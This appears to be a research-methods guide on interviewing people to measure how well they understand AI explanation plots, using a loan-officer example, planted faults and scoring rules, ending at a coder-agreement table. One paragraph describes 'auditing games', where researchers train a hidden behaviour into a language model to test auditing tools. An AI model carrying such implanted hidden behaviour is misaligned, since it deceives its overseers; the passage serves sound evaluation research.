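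A participant who is asked about a relationship in a plot may describe it and not mention any doubts. An interviewer could bring out those doubts by asking, "Is there anything in this plot you would want to check?" Every participant should get this question about every plot, and some of the plots should have no fault. Otherwise, someone who is suspicious of everything would get a perfect score, and the researchers couldn't tell her from someone who understands the plots.

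### What the participants' remarks add to the counts

One participant who used the GAM package saw the peak at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP plot about age, and concluded "All's good!" with a confidence of 7. The test was bound to agree with the plot because it used the same altered data as the model. Both participants read the pattern correctly, but they used the plot to justify it when they should have questioned it. Counting misses alone would not distinguish them from people who never saw the peak.

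Some participants trusted the tools because other people did. One SHAP user admitted they didn't fully understand SHAP values, but reasoned that the tool was popular and that its makers must have had a reason for showing them. Kaur and colleagues call this kind of reliance misuse. Another participant instead noticed a gap in their own understanding and began to doubt how SHAP calculates its scores. They said "Now I want to go back and check all my answers", and eventually stopped relying on the tool.

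### The survey of 197 data scientists

To see how common these misunderstandings were, Kaur and colleagues put the same data, models and plots into an online survey. They received 253 responses and kept 197 after removing those with gibberish or the same text in every open field. Respondents could not explore the data themselves, so the survey showed them the results of commands that people had often run in the sessions.

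The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either GAM or SHAP plots, in either normal or manipulated form. In the manipulated global and local plots, they had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This served as a control, since people who understand a plot should react when its content stops making sense. Participants with manipulated plots did react a little. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as confident as the others that they understood the plots, and about as willing to put the model into use. Across all conditions, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness, 14.2% were neutral, and about two thirds considered it more ready than not.

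The survey also asked what the axes of each plot represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value. Three of the researchers rated respondents' descriptions of this axis on a four-level scale, discussing them until they agreed.

| Rating of the description | Local plot | Single-feature plot | Global plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: explains what the values represent | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
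| Partly accurate: correct but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Superficial: repeats the title of the axis | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Not understood | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

The top row probably understates what people knew. "SHAP value" is a reasonable answer to a survey question about what an axis labelled "Shap value" represents, and a survey gives no chance to ask what the person means by it. An interviewer could ask, and some of the people in the third row might have moved up. The survey format doesn't explain the bottom row as easily. Around half of the participants gave wrong descriptions, often saying that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data. In the loan example, this would be like mistaking the income bar of 0.25 for the applicant's approval score.

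The survey also had four multiple-choice questions with known answers, such as which feature was the third most important. Participants with GAM plots did better on these than participants with SHAP plots and were more confident. The two groups saw explanations of different models, so the plots may not be the only reason for the difference.

Confidence in understanding the plots correlated with accuracy on the four questions (r = 0.49, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), so a loan officer who is very sure of her reading is more likely to be right than one who is not. But the correlation doesn't show whether the ratings are too high overall, because it would stay the same if everybody added a point to their rating. The other results suggest that they were too high. People in the sessions averaged 5.6 out of 7 while missing more than half of the problems, and hardly anyone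 in the survey could explain the score axis. The correlation also concerns only how well people read the display. Somebody can correctly and confidently pick out the third-longest bar without knowing what its length means.

Participants with more machine learning experience tended to read the plots more accurately and to be more reluctant to put the model into use, but there were exceptions. A participant with two months of experience was worried by the peak in the late thirties, while one with four years saw no "red flags" in the manipulated plots.

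### What changes when a tutorial comes first

The participants in 2020 may have needed better teaching. Their printed tutorial, based on the packages' own documentation, explained the values in the plots, but most of them were still confused about what the numbers meant. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) therefore put a tutorial of about 40 minutes before the main task, with checkpoint questions to show whether participants had understood the lesson before they moved on.

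The tool in this study shows the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a piece of information supports one hypothesis over another. If people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without it, a fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis. Ten machine-learning practitioners thought aloud as they used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Two of the researchers had written an answer key in advance, and an answer counted as correct if it covered the main point, regardless of wording.

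Seven of the ten participants struggled in the tutorial with prior class probabilities, or how common each category is before the model processes an article. They spent a third of their tutorial time on this, and most ignored the probabilities or used them incorrectly. Yet in the main task they correctly answered questions where these probabilities mattered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the information indirectly, through the class probabilities the tool displayed. An interviewer who only asked them to explain prior probabilities would have underestimated what they could do.

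Seven of the ten participants answered accurately in the second part of the task, which included questions about why the model had ruled out certain categories. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused negative weights with negative feature values. A feature with a negative value, such as a sentiment score below zero, can still count in favour of a category. The researchers could identify this misunderstanding because they heard participants reason aloud.

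These results look better than those of 2020, but they don't show that the tutorial was the reason. The researchers used another tool and, more importantly, planted no faults. Their questions had answers that participants could find with the tool, whereas a data scientist in the earlier study had to realize that the plot was showing something it shouldn't. Participants who spent longer on the tutorial tended to answer more accurately, but they chose how long to spend, and people who read a tutorial carefully probably answer questions carefully as well.

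A tutorial can also make correct answers harder to interpret, because they may show only that the participant can follow a worked example. One participant reported going back to the tutorial's example to work out how to answer questions in the main task. For the loan interview, the team should give officers whatever introduction they would get at the bank, even if that is a one-page leaflet or nothing at all. Any worked example should come from another subject, such as heating costs, and should not contain the planted fault. The team should also keep the answers to checkpoint questions, so that it can tell officers who never learned what a bar means from those who learned it but didn't use it.

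### Realism and the choice of faults

In the income study, the number of participants who detected a problem ranged from 1 to 10 out of 11, depending on the problem, even though the same people saw all the problems in the same session. The average of 2.5 problems out of six therefore depends heavily on which problems Kaur and colleagues included. Four of the problems in the table were faults in the data: the ages, the names for federal employers, the double education feature and the ranges of working hours. Participants found 11 of these in total, an average of one each. The other two problems were questions about what a model or a set of plots can be good for, and participants gave 18 satisfactory answers out of a possible 22. A data scientist could recognize that a model from 1994 might be out of date without looking at any plots. For judging whether explanation tools help people find faults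 in data, one in four is a better summary than 2.5 in six.

Researchers learn little about an explanation tool from a fault that people can find without it. The simplest check is to give the task, without the explanation plots, to a few people who won't be in the study. If most of them find the fault, the researchers need a harder one. If nobody finds the fault even with the plots, the researchers also learn little, because the plots may not contain enough information.

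A task with planted faults is less realistic than participants' own work. Most participants in the income study didn't know the dataset, and the model wasn't theirs. With their own data, they might have remembered that somebody had filled in missing ages and become suspicious at once. They might also have been less critical of a model they had spent months building. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues considered observing people with their own models but decided against it, partly because of data access problems and partly because it would have been hard to find patterns across such different settings. Real models are also difficult to use in a study that needs known answers, because nobody has a complete list of their faults.

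The pilot interviews were a good compromise, since the planted problems at least resembled ones that data scientists had described. A team studying loan officers could similarly ask a few of them which mistakes they have come across in applications or scores, recreate two or three of those mistakes in a practice model, and use applicants like those the officers normally see.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

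Some recent tools let users look inside a model with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks the model's internal activity into components called features. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable concept. A feature might respond to mentions of hostages, for example, or to text in an image.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers around a task involving two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first, writing on a picture overrides what the picture shows, so the model misclassifies a banana. In the second, the model assigns a lower-status job when a woman replaces a man in the image. The model already had these faults, and the researchers chose images to show them. Participants first looked at which components of the model had contributed to a prediction.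 They then got a slider to weaken or strengthen a component, a technique called steering. After each phase, the interviewer asked about their understanding, confidence, trust and strategy.

Seven of the eight participants recognized the first fault and all eight recognized the second, a much higher rate than in the 2020 results. All eight also corrected both predictions with the slider. Labarta and colleagues warn against reading too much into this success. The faults were easy to see, and the correct label was shown next to each image, so participants knew when a prediction was wrong. One participant asked for a case where they "genuinely could not figure it out on their own". The average number of attempts fell from 2.1 in the first task to 1.5 in the second, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain the improvement.

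The interviews also showed that success in the task had little to do with understanding the tool. Only one participant understood that the slider multiplies a component's activity, so that −1 removes it and +1 doubles it. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought of fine-tuning, which would mean training the model further. One participant fixed the banana prediction on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the component responsible. Misunderstanding the slider may not matter to someone who only wants to correct one prediction, but it would matter to a user who believes the slider has permanently changed the model.

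The evidence is thinner for tools that display the inside of language models. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a viewer for finding and testing components that correspond to a concept. After 20 minutes of training, twelve computer science students had to find the component most relevant to "negative emotions". They then explored a topic of their own, filled in a questionnaire and took part in a semi-structured interview. The average ratings were all above 4 out of 5, including 4.42 for whether one of the views helped them understand what a component means. These ratings are self-reports, and the paper notes that the guided tasks may not represent the complexity of real research.

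Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to checking understanding. They gave five doctoral students a tutorial and practice questions on a viewer called SAEfarer, partly to make sure the students could read its displays. The students then had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic, followed by an interview about the tool. The study aimed to find out how to improve the viewer, and open exploration worked well for that. Several students found components associated with many errors, looked at the short text excerpts, and thought the model's errors seemed reasonable. Without the whole article, they could not tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong.

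If the researchers had mislabelled some articles on purpose, they could have known the answer. They could then have asked students what they thought was going on, and seen who blamed the model, who blamed the label and who recognized that the excerpts weren't enough to decide. They could also have trained the classifier on altered articles, for instance by adding a particular name to many of the business stories, and seen whether users of the viewer discovered that the model relied on that name.

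*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes auditing games, a similar method for evaluating tools that doesn't use interviews. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a language model and measure how much a tool helps an auditing agent uncover it. The paper compares an agent with the tool to one without it, to separate the tool's contribution from what the agent would have found anyway. It cautions that results can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and that success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. The same caution applies to faults that an interviewer plants.

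The 2020 pattern therefore holds only in part. Labarta and colleagues' participants found nearly all the faults, probably because the faults were obvious, but most participants misunderstood the control they were using. Neither of the two studies of language-model viewers planted a fault, so they don't show whether users of these tools would overlook one and still feel confident.

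## When to ask: before, during, after and weeks later

Suppose a loan officer misses the planted fault in the "years in the job" bar. An interviewer can ask her why while she is looking at the bar, a minute after she has finished, or two weeks later. Asking while she is looking may make her notice the fault. After two weeks, she has probably forgotten what she looked at, and she may give a sensible reason that she didn't think of at the time. Every moment has a drawback, so it often helps to ask more than once.

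### Before the first plot

A baseline interview records what the officer believes before she sees the tool. She may already be sure that the bank's model relies mostly on income. If she says so again after an hour with the plots, her answer is not evidence that she learned it from them.

In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues held a baseline interview before installing a system that predicted whether a manager was open to interruption. Most of the interview was about ordinary work. The managers' staff explained that they looked at whether the office door was closed and listened for talking, and some also checked the manager's online calendar. At the end, the researchers asked how a computer might make such a prediction. The system could detect talking but had no information about the door or the calendar appointments. When participants later said it used the calendar, they were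 probably attributing their own habits to it.

The baseline can also create beliefs. An officer who has never wondered how the model works has to come up with a theory when asked, and may then look to confirm it in the first plot. The interviewer can limit this by asking mostly about the officer's current work and by not mentioning bars or averages.

For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis, to find out what information doctors need when they are introduced to such an assistant. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" (whether it tends to grade cancers severely, for instance) and what its designers had optimized it for. They compared this with what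 they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

Interviewing the pathologists at all three points makes sense for learning what they wanted to know, because people can't ask about a model's odd behaviour until they have seen some of it. But a study of what they understood would also have needed questions with known answers at each point.

### While the officer works

Block and Ragan describe the classic think-aloud procedure in *Micro-entries*. The researcher demonstrates with an example, then interrupts the participant only after a set period of silence, with a simple reminder to talk. In the loan study, the interviewer could say "Please keep talking" after 15 seconds of silence and otherwise say nothing.

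If the officer says "six years, plus 0.20, good" and moves on, the team knows that she read the bar and voiced no doubts about it. This is hard to establish later, when she may believe that the bar always looked odd to her. But people tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding, which is when the team most wants to hear them. The interviewer can note the time of each long silence and ask about it afterwards.

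A question such as "Why do you think that bar is so long?" interferes with the officer's task more than a reminder to talk does. It switches her from reviewing an application to explaining a plot, and it shows her that the bar deserves attention. If the task has a planted fault, the interviewer should save all such questions until the officer has made her decision.

Other studies need users to explain their thinking while they use the tool, for instance to find out which part of a display changed a user's mind. Block and Ragan propose micro-entries for this, which are short notes that users write beside the tool as they work. The software repeatedly prompts users to say what pattern they notice and how they would explain it. It records the time of each entry and keeps earlier versions when users revise them.

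Block and Ragan illustrate this with an invented user, Shelly, who is inspecting an image classifier. After 14 minutes she wonders whether "tench" are people or fish, because the model seems to respond to faces and fingers. A minute later she decides they are fish. At 20 minutes she suspects the training photos show people holding up a fish they have caught. An interviewer who spoke to her only at the end would probably hear about the photos but not about her earlier confusion.

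Block and Ragan borrow from microgenetic studies, in which researchers test learners often enough to catch the moment of an insight. Those studies assume that testing doesn't affect what people do, whereas Block and Ragan hope that writing micro-entries will make users think harder. They also warn that the prompts can interrupt a train of thought, and that people may feel obliged to supply a reason they didn't have before. They acknowledge that it would be hard to tell whether users made a discovery because they reflected or because they had somewhere to keep notes. Their paper doesn't test the method with real participants. The method is a reasonable way to improve a display but a poor way to show that people understand the display unaided.

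### Straight after the task

Questions about the reasoning behind a decision can wait until the officer has made it, but not much longer. In cued retrospection, the interviewer replays part of the session or shows screenshots and asks about particular moments. Without such a cue, people tend to overgeneralize and forget details, according to Block and Ragan. An officer who says "I always compare applicants" may be describing how she thinks she works rather than what she did.

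The interviewer could show her the screen from minute 19 and ask, "What were you looking at here?" and then "What did you think at that point?" These questions are safer than "Why did you approve this one?", because she may well answer that with a justification she has only just put together. The team can check parts of her answer against the recording. If she says she compared the two bars but the recording shows that she never opened the second plot, her account is wrong.

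People watching a replay still forget some of their original thoughts and invent others. Researchers disagree about how well people can report their own reasoning, even in good conditions. Phrases such as "at first I thought" are useful hints that somebody changed her mind, but people can also use them to tidy up a story. Where the think-aloud and the retrospective account differ on what the officer noticed, the team should generally believe the think-aloud.

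Block and Ragan also describe asking participants when they made the mistake. This can uncover the faulty step in their reasoning, but it also tells them they made a mistake, so in the loan interview it would have to come after every other question about that application.

Tullio and colleagues could not replay anything because staff walked past the managers' doors at unpredictable times. Instead, they put a five-question survey on the door screens and used the answers in interviews to help people recall particular visits. The idea is good, but people filled in the survey less often as the study went on. Of the 43 surveys completed over the whole study, 29 came in the first two weeks.

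### Weeks later

The six-week study by Tullio and colleagues is still one of the closest models for repeated interviews about understanding. In a university's human resources department, screens outside four managers' offices showed a colour between red (do not interrupt) and green, calculated from signals such as typing and talking. The researchers interviewed eight of the managers' staff five times, once before the installation and then about once a week, for 30 to 60 minutes each time.

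After the installation, the interviews covered the same four points each week. Participants said what they thought the computer could sense, how important each signal was, and how the system combined the signals. They then compared this account with what they had seen the screens do. The researchers had switched off further learning in the system, so any change in the answers came from the participants. Anyone repeating interviews about a SHAP plot should likewise make sure the bank doesn't retrain its model in between.

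Participants named fewer signals as the weeks passed. In the last week they mentioned, on average, only 1.75 of the signals they had listed in the first. The number of correct signals hardly changed, from 2.1 to 2.0, but participants had mostly stopped naming wrong ones, so a larger share of their answers was correct. A team that counted only correct statements would have missed this improvement and concluded that participants had learned nothing.

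Some participants ruled out signals for poor reasons. One ruled out sound because the screen hadn't changed after she talked in her manager's office, but the system did use sound. Another ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", and the system didn't use them.

Their ideas about how the system combined the signals barely changed. Two participants believed it used a simple list of rules, two a ranked list of activities, and three a comparison with average levels of activity, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When an interviewer asked why the screen would be red although the manager was free, this participant suggested that the manager had forgotten to press the key.

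In one of the two buildings, the screens also listed up to three signals that had contributed most to the current colour. This made no significant difference to how many correct signals people named. Participants picked up new signals from the screen but, except for sound, they had nearly always stopped mentioning them by the next interview. The display would have looked much more effective in an interview on the same day than it did in one a week later. The study had eight participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

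Wrong ideas are not always so hard to correct. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues taught people how a music recommender was structured, and found that these people quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning. This is consistent with Tullio and colleagues' suspicion that their screens gave people details about the signals but not how the signals fitted together.

The results of a follow-up interview also depend on what participants receive in the meantime. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes training materials based partly on the pathologists' earlier requests. Twenty pathologists read them before an eight-week study and got a short summary every week to refresh their memory. Weekly reminders are sensible if the aim is to help doctors use an assistant well, but an interview testing them at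 the end would have shown what they knew with those reminders rather than what they remembered from one lesson.

Few recent longitudinal studies have tracked understanding, and the three described here don't show whether people's beliefs about a system became more accurate. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful from session to session, and felt closer to it, whether or not it was personalized. They might have felt the same about a chatbot they misunderstood. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measured people's responses to an AI companion every week for four weeks, the minimum that earlier work suggests for seeing nonlinear patterns. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team for 18 months as it developed a system that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The paper describes an evolving process of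 finding out what explanations the system needs, which is a good argument for returning to users once they have a working version.

### How much does asking teach?

An interview can improve the understanding it is supposed to measure. When the officer explains the plot to an imaginary colleague, she may realize she can't say what the 0.40 is, look at the plot again and work it out. Block and Ragan, who point out that teachers use reflection for this reason, expect users who reason through their ideas to end up with more consistent ones.

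The Tullio study suggests that questioning people doesn't automatically correct their misunderstandings. Its participants described their whole theory of the system week after week, and most of the wrong theories persisted. Perhaps the repetition helped preserve them, because people remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. Tullio and colleagues see the stability as a sign that their interviews were reliable, which is plausible, but people repeating old answers would produce the same stability.

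The interviews may also have helped participants discard wrong signals, because people who know that a researcher will return next week with the same questions have a reason to watch the screen. Some participants avoided discussing the system with each other because they worried that this would be "cheating", so they evidently saw the interviews as a kind of test. Every participant had all the interviews, so the study can't show how staff would have done without them.

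### Meeting the faults first or last

Users' final understanding can also depend on the order in which they saw the system succeed and fail. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this in an online experiment, reported in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*. They analysed data from 110 students, after excluding six who failed an attention check.

The students used a tool that searches cooking videos for activities. They had to check whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the system detected well, four involved things it often got wrong, and the ninth was the attention check. Half of the students started with the system's strengths and the other half with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the parts of a video the system had based its answer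 on. Afterwards, everyone estimated how accurately the system detected various items and predicted its output for 12 combinations of a picture and a search.

Students who had seen the strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, probably because they relied too much on the system. Those who had seen the weaknesses first underestimated how well the system detected the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates. Both differences were statistically significant but modest, with the order accounting for about 6% of the variation in each (partial η² = 0.058 and 0.056). The order had no significant effect on how well students judged the system's weaknesses.

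Explanations didn't remove the effect of the order or improve students' predictions, which were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations (guessing would give 50%). But students who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

All the students had worked through the same rules before they answered the questions. If Nourani and colleagues had asked halfway through, one group would have seen mainly successes and the other mainly failures, so their answers would have been expected to differ. The same problem arises when an interviewer questions loan officers during a task and each has reached a different application.

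The position of the planted fault therefore matters in the loan study. An officer who sees it early may distrust every later bar, while one who sees it late has had time to get used to bars that make sense. The team can show it early to half of the officers and late to the others. Eight officers are too few to measure the effect of the order, but splitting them this way keeps the order from pushing all the answers in the same direction.

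### A 60-minute schedule

The schedule below uses the 12 questions from the sample guide. It assumes the bank hasn't introduced the plots yet, so officers won't use them between the two interviews.

| Minutes | What happens | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Introduction; practice in thinking aloud with a heating bill | Officers get used to talking without learning anything about the plot |
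| 5–11 | Baseline: how do you judge an application now, and how might a computer do it? | Records beliefs that the plot can't have caused |
| 11–13 | The bank's one-page leaflet | Officers get the help they would get at work |
| 13–26 | Six applications with plots, thinking aloud; two of them show the fault | No questions, so nothing draws attention to the fault |
| 26–34 | Screenshots of two or three moments: what were you looking at, and what did you think? | Memories are fresh |
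| 34–40 | Questions 1 and 2: open question and teach-back | Officers use their own words |
| 40–42 | Rating scales for satisfaction and trust | Officers have thought about the plot, but no test has shown them what they missed |
| 42–57 | Questions 3 to 11 | Each one may teach officers something |
| 57–60 | Question 12; date of the second interview | Separates second thoughts from first answers |

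Rating scales, like specific questions, can give officers ideas to repeat in their answers, so they come after the open questions. An officer who has just rated how predictable the system is may mention predictability when asked what she thinks of the plot, even though she hadn't thought of it before. *Explaining AI Without Code* put its questionnaires before the open questions. That order does less harm in a study that collects feedback, as this one did, than in a test of understanding, but readers can't tell which topics participants would have raised by themselves.

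The order in the table also has a drawback. Struggling to explain the plot may lower the officer's rating of how well she understands it, so the team won't learn how well she felt she understood it straight after the task. If this matters, the interviewer can ask for one rating at minute 26: "How well do you understand these plots, from 1 to 7?" This question doesn't give her any information she could use in later answers.

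The schedule is tightest from question 3 to question 11, with about 100 seconds per question. If the pilot interviews run over, the team should cut an application or a screenshot before cutting the follow-ups.

### Two weeks later, with and without the first interview

The second interview takes about 30 minutes. For the first five minutes, the officer describes or sketches the plot from memory, because seeing it would remind her of what it contains. The interviewer then shows her a new applicant's plot and asks questions 1 to 11 again with different numbers, so that she can't just remember that the covered score was 0.30. Last, they go through the six statements of the reference account so that the interviewer can correct any misunderstandings. When introducing the first interview, the interviewer has to promise these corrections for "our second meeting", and anyone who drops out should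 get them by post.

If the officers were going to use real plots during the two weeks, the interviewer would have to correct dangerous misunderstandings at the first meeting. The follow-up would then measure how well the corrections had lasted. Two weeks is practical because people have time to forget details, but most will still be in the study. A single follow-up can show that understanding has changed but not when, so a team that wants to track the change needs several.

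With this schedule, the team can't tell whether officers learned something from the plots or from answering questions about them. To find out, the team can randomly choose half of the officers to skip the first interview. These officers read the leaflet and review the same six applications in silence, then spend the rest of the hour on further applications with plots, so that they don't get less practice than the others. Two weeks later, everyone has the same interview.

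Suppose that officers who had the first interview express 3.5 of the six statements correctly that day, on average, and 4.0 two weeks later, while officers who skipped it express only 3.0 at the later interview. The questioning then raised the later result by about one statement, and 3.0 is the better estimate for colleagues who will use the plots without an interviewer. Without the second group, the results would suggest that understanding of the plot lasts and even improves. The first interview could also lower the later result, if it led officers to commit to a wrong explanation.

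Comparing groups requires a much larger study. With four officers in each group, a single person who gets six statements right instead of two changes the group's average by a whole statement. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 statements, the team needs about 36 officers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one statement at the usual 5% significance level. The officers also mustn't discuss the questions with each other until the second interview is over, which is difficult when they share an office.

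## Coding transcripts and scoring understanding

To compare officers who had the first interview with officers who skipped it, the team needs figures such as "3.5 of the six statements". To get these from a recording, someone has to transcribe the speech, decide which remarks count as claims about the plot, and judge each claim. Two careful people can reach different results at any of these steps, so researchers have to report how they did each one.

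### From the recording to a transcript

People point at a plot while they explain it, so the transcript needs a column for what the officer did on the screen. Without it, "this one" could mean any of the three bars. In the invented extract below, an officer answers question 2 of the guide by explaining the plot to an imaginary colleague.

| Time | Officer's words | Screen and notes |
|---|---|---|
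| 36:02 | "You start here, at 0.40. That's the pass mark... no, the average of everybody's scores." | Points at 0.40 |
| 36:15 | "This one is what her income did to her score." | Points at the income bar |
| 36:24 | "Put them all on top of that and you get her 0.60." | Moves the pointer along all three bars |
| 36:37 | "It also tells you she'd have 0.70 with this one gone." | Points at the bar for debts; when asked what "gone" means, says "paid off" |
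| 36:52 | "And it shows that a good salary makes people pay back." | Points at the income bar |

The note in the fourth row matters because "with this one gone" might have meant "if the model didn't know about her debts", which is a different claim and is true for some models. The interviewer asked, so the team knows that the officer was talking about paying the debts off.

The transcriber should leave in hesitations and false starts. This officer took the 0.40 for the pass mark and corrected herself at once. A tidied transcript would hide that misreading, which a designer would want to know about. Speech recognition software can do most of the typing, but somebody should check every passage with a number or a negation against the recording, since "0.14" for "0.40" or a lost "not" makes a true claim false.

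### Codes from the data and codes fixed in advance

A code is a label that a researcher gives to a passage so that she can compare it with similar ones. Some teams create codes as they read. A researcher might notice that one officer says the applicant's debts "let her down" and another calls income "her best subject", and label both passages "bar as a mark". Teams can use codes like this to answer an open question, such as how officers think about the plot, and to find misreadings that nobody foresaw.

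Researchers can also write codes before they read the transcripts. The loan team could write one for each of the six statements in the reference account and record whether an officer expressed the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. With these codes, the team can answer narrower questions, such as how many officers know that the bars add up to the score. It can also compare officers, but it will overlook whatever isn't on its list.

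A team can use both kinds on the same transcripts, preferably starting with the open reading. Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, point out that nobody reads data without theoretical assumptions. A researcher who has just spent a week checking answers against six statements will probably read those statements into the transcripts. It may help to give the open reading to a colleague who hasn't seen the reference account.

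Researchers usually do the open reading with thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns of meaning across a set of interviews or other texts. Braun and Clarke's version has six phases: the researcher gets to know the data and takes notes, codes everything systematically, builds initial themes from the codes, reviews the themes, defines and names them, and writes the report. Braun and Clarke don't want anyone to follow the phases rigidly, and they expect experienced researchers to move back and forth between them.

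Braun and Clarke use "code" for a single observation and "theme" for several observations that share a central idea. They complain that many published "themes" are only topics. In the loan study, "comments on the debts bar" would be a topic, because it covers both officers who understood the bar and officers who didn't. "Officers read the bars as marks for the applicant's conduct" would be a theme. It could include comments that the debts "let her down", praise for her years in the job, and the advice to pay off the debts and "get the points back". Scoring can only count how many officers wrongly expect the applicant to improve a bar by behaving better, while this theme offers a possible explanation, which is that they think of the bar as a mark.

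Researchers easily become attached to a theme like this, so they should search the transcripts for contrary cases. Braun and Clarke mention a researcher who studied foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong and looked for contrary as well as similar language in his data. A contrary case in the loan study might be an officer who says that the debts "let her down" but correctly answers, at question 9, that the plot doesn't show what paying them off would do. If several officers do this, the talk of marks may be only a figure of speech, and the team should drop its explanation.

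### Counting true and false claims

To score an answer, the team first breaks it into propositions, which are single claims that can be true or false. *Measures for explainable AI* illustrates this with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control. The expert says that a control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation from a magnet and calculates the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator, and the cruise control adjusts the engine speed until it is switched off. By the paper's count, the explanation contains ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as "the magnet is mounted on the drive shaft"). Researchers can break down a user's explanation in the same way and calculate what percentage of it matches the expert's.

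The paper's wording doesn't make clear what to divide by. If researchers divide the matches by the number of propositions in the user's explanation, they learn how much of what the user said was right. If they divide by the expert's six, they learn how much of the expert's explanation the user covered. The paper says that the percentage can suggest how complete a mental model is, which only fits the second calculation. The loan team needs both figures:

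completeness = statements in the reference account that the participant expressed correctly ÷ all statements in the account

correctness = the participant's true claims ÷ all her claims

The officer in the extract made five claims. Her "pass mark" isn't among them because she took it back.

| Claim | True? | Reference account |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.40 is the average of the scores | Yes | Matches statement 1 |
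| The income bar is what this applicant's income did to her score | Yes | Matches statement 2 |
| The 0.40 and the bars together make 0.60 | Yes | Matches statement 3 |
| The plot shows that she would get 0.70 if she paid off her debts | No | Contradicts statement 6 |
| The plot shows that a good salary makes people repay | No | Contradicts statement 4 |

Her completeness is 3/6 = 0.50 and her correctness is 3/5 = 0.60.

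Either figure alone could mislead. If she had made ten more false claims, her completeness would still be 0.50, but her correctness would drop to 3/15, or 0.20. An officer who says only that the plot starts from the average score has a correctness of 1.00 but a completeness of 1/6, or 0.17. In Tullio and colleagues' study of the door screens, participants' correctness rose over the weeks while their completeness hardly changed.

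The tally that Schrills and Franke propose counts only correct elements, missing elements and correct relations. It would not penalize an officer who wrongly added that the model uses the applicant's age, whereas a correctness score would.

Both figures depend on how the coders divide and match what people said, so they are less exact than they look. A coder might split the officer's second claim into two, about what the bar stands for and whose score it concerns. Her correctness would then be 4/6 = 0.67, although she knows no more than before. Her completeness would stay the same because the account always has six statements. One workable rule is to count repetitions once and never split a remark that matches a single statement.

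Matching can be harder than splitting. In the cruise-control example, a participant says that the unit "has to know how fast the car is going". A generous coder would match this with the expert's proposition that the control unit calculates the speed, while a strict coder would want the participant to mention the calculation. Either choice is defensible as long as the team writes it down, with an example, and applies it to every participant.

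Some claims have no counterpart in the account. If the officer correctly says that red bars lower the score, the claim counts towards her correctness but not her completeness. If she predicts a score of 0.70 without saying that the plot shows it, the team can't check the prediction against the account, but it can set the applicant's debts to zero and run the model again. If the team doesn't have access to the model, it should leave the prediction out of the calculation and say so.

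A count for each statement is more useful to report than an average. A designer can see what to fix from "Seven of eight officers expressed statement 3 and one expressed statement 6", but not from "mean completeness 0.55". Missing statement 6 is more dangerous than missing statement 5, because an officer may pass the mistake on to an applicant, but either omission lowers her score by a sixth of a point. *Measures for explainable AI* names coherence and usefulness as further qualities of a good mental model, and neither the counts nor the average measures them.

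A quicker alternative is to grade each answer as a whole, as Kaur and colleagues did with their four levels. But a single grade for this officer's answer would not show that the first half is right and the second half is wrong.

### What silence means

The officer didn't mention correlated features, so statement 5 lowered her completeness. But she may well know about them, since few people would mention them when explaining a plot to a beginner.

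The team can deal with this by calculating completeness twice, once from the answers to questions 1 and 2 and once after question 11. If the officer explains in answer to question 11 that income and tax can share the credit, she has expressed four of the six statements, so her second figure is 4/6 = 0.67. The first figure shows what she brings up by herself. The second is closer to what she knows, although some of the questions may have helped her work it out.

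It also helps to code omissions separately from contradictions. In the teach-back, the participant expressed three statements, contradicted two and left one out. The contradictions are fairly strong evidence of false beliefs, but the omission is hardly evidence of anything until someone asks her about it. If she then says she has no idea, the team should record this as a separate result, "asked but didn't know".

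### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

A single coder might be lenient, tired or wrong about SHAP, so two people should judge at least some of the answers independently. Neither should know which officers had the first interview. For example, they could each mark 40 answers, five from each of eight officers, as accurate or inaccurate.

| | Coder B: accurate | Coder B: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
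| Coder A: accurate | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Coder A: inaccurate | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 40 |

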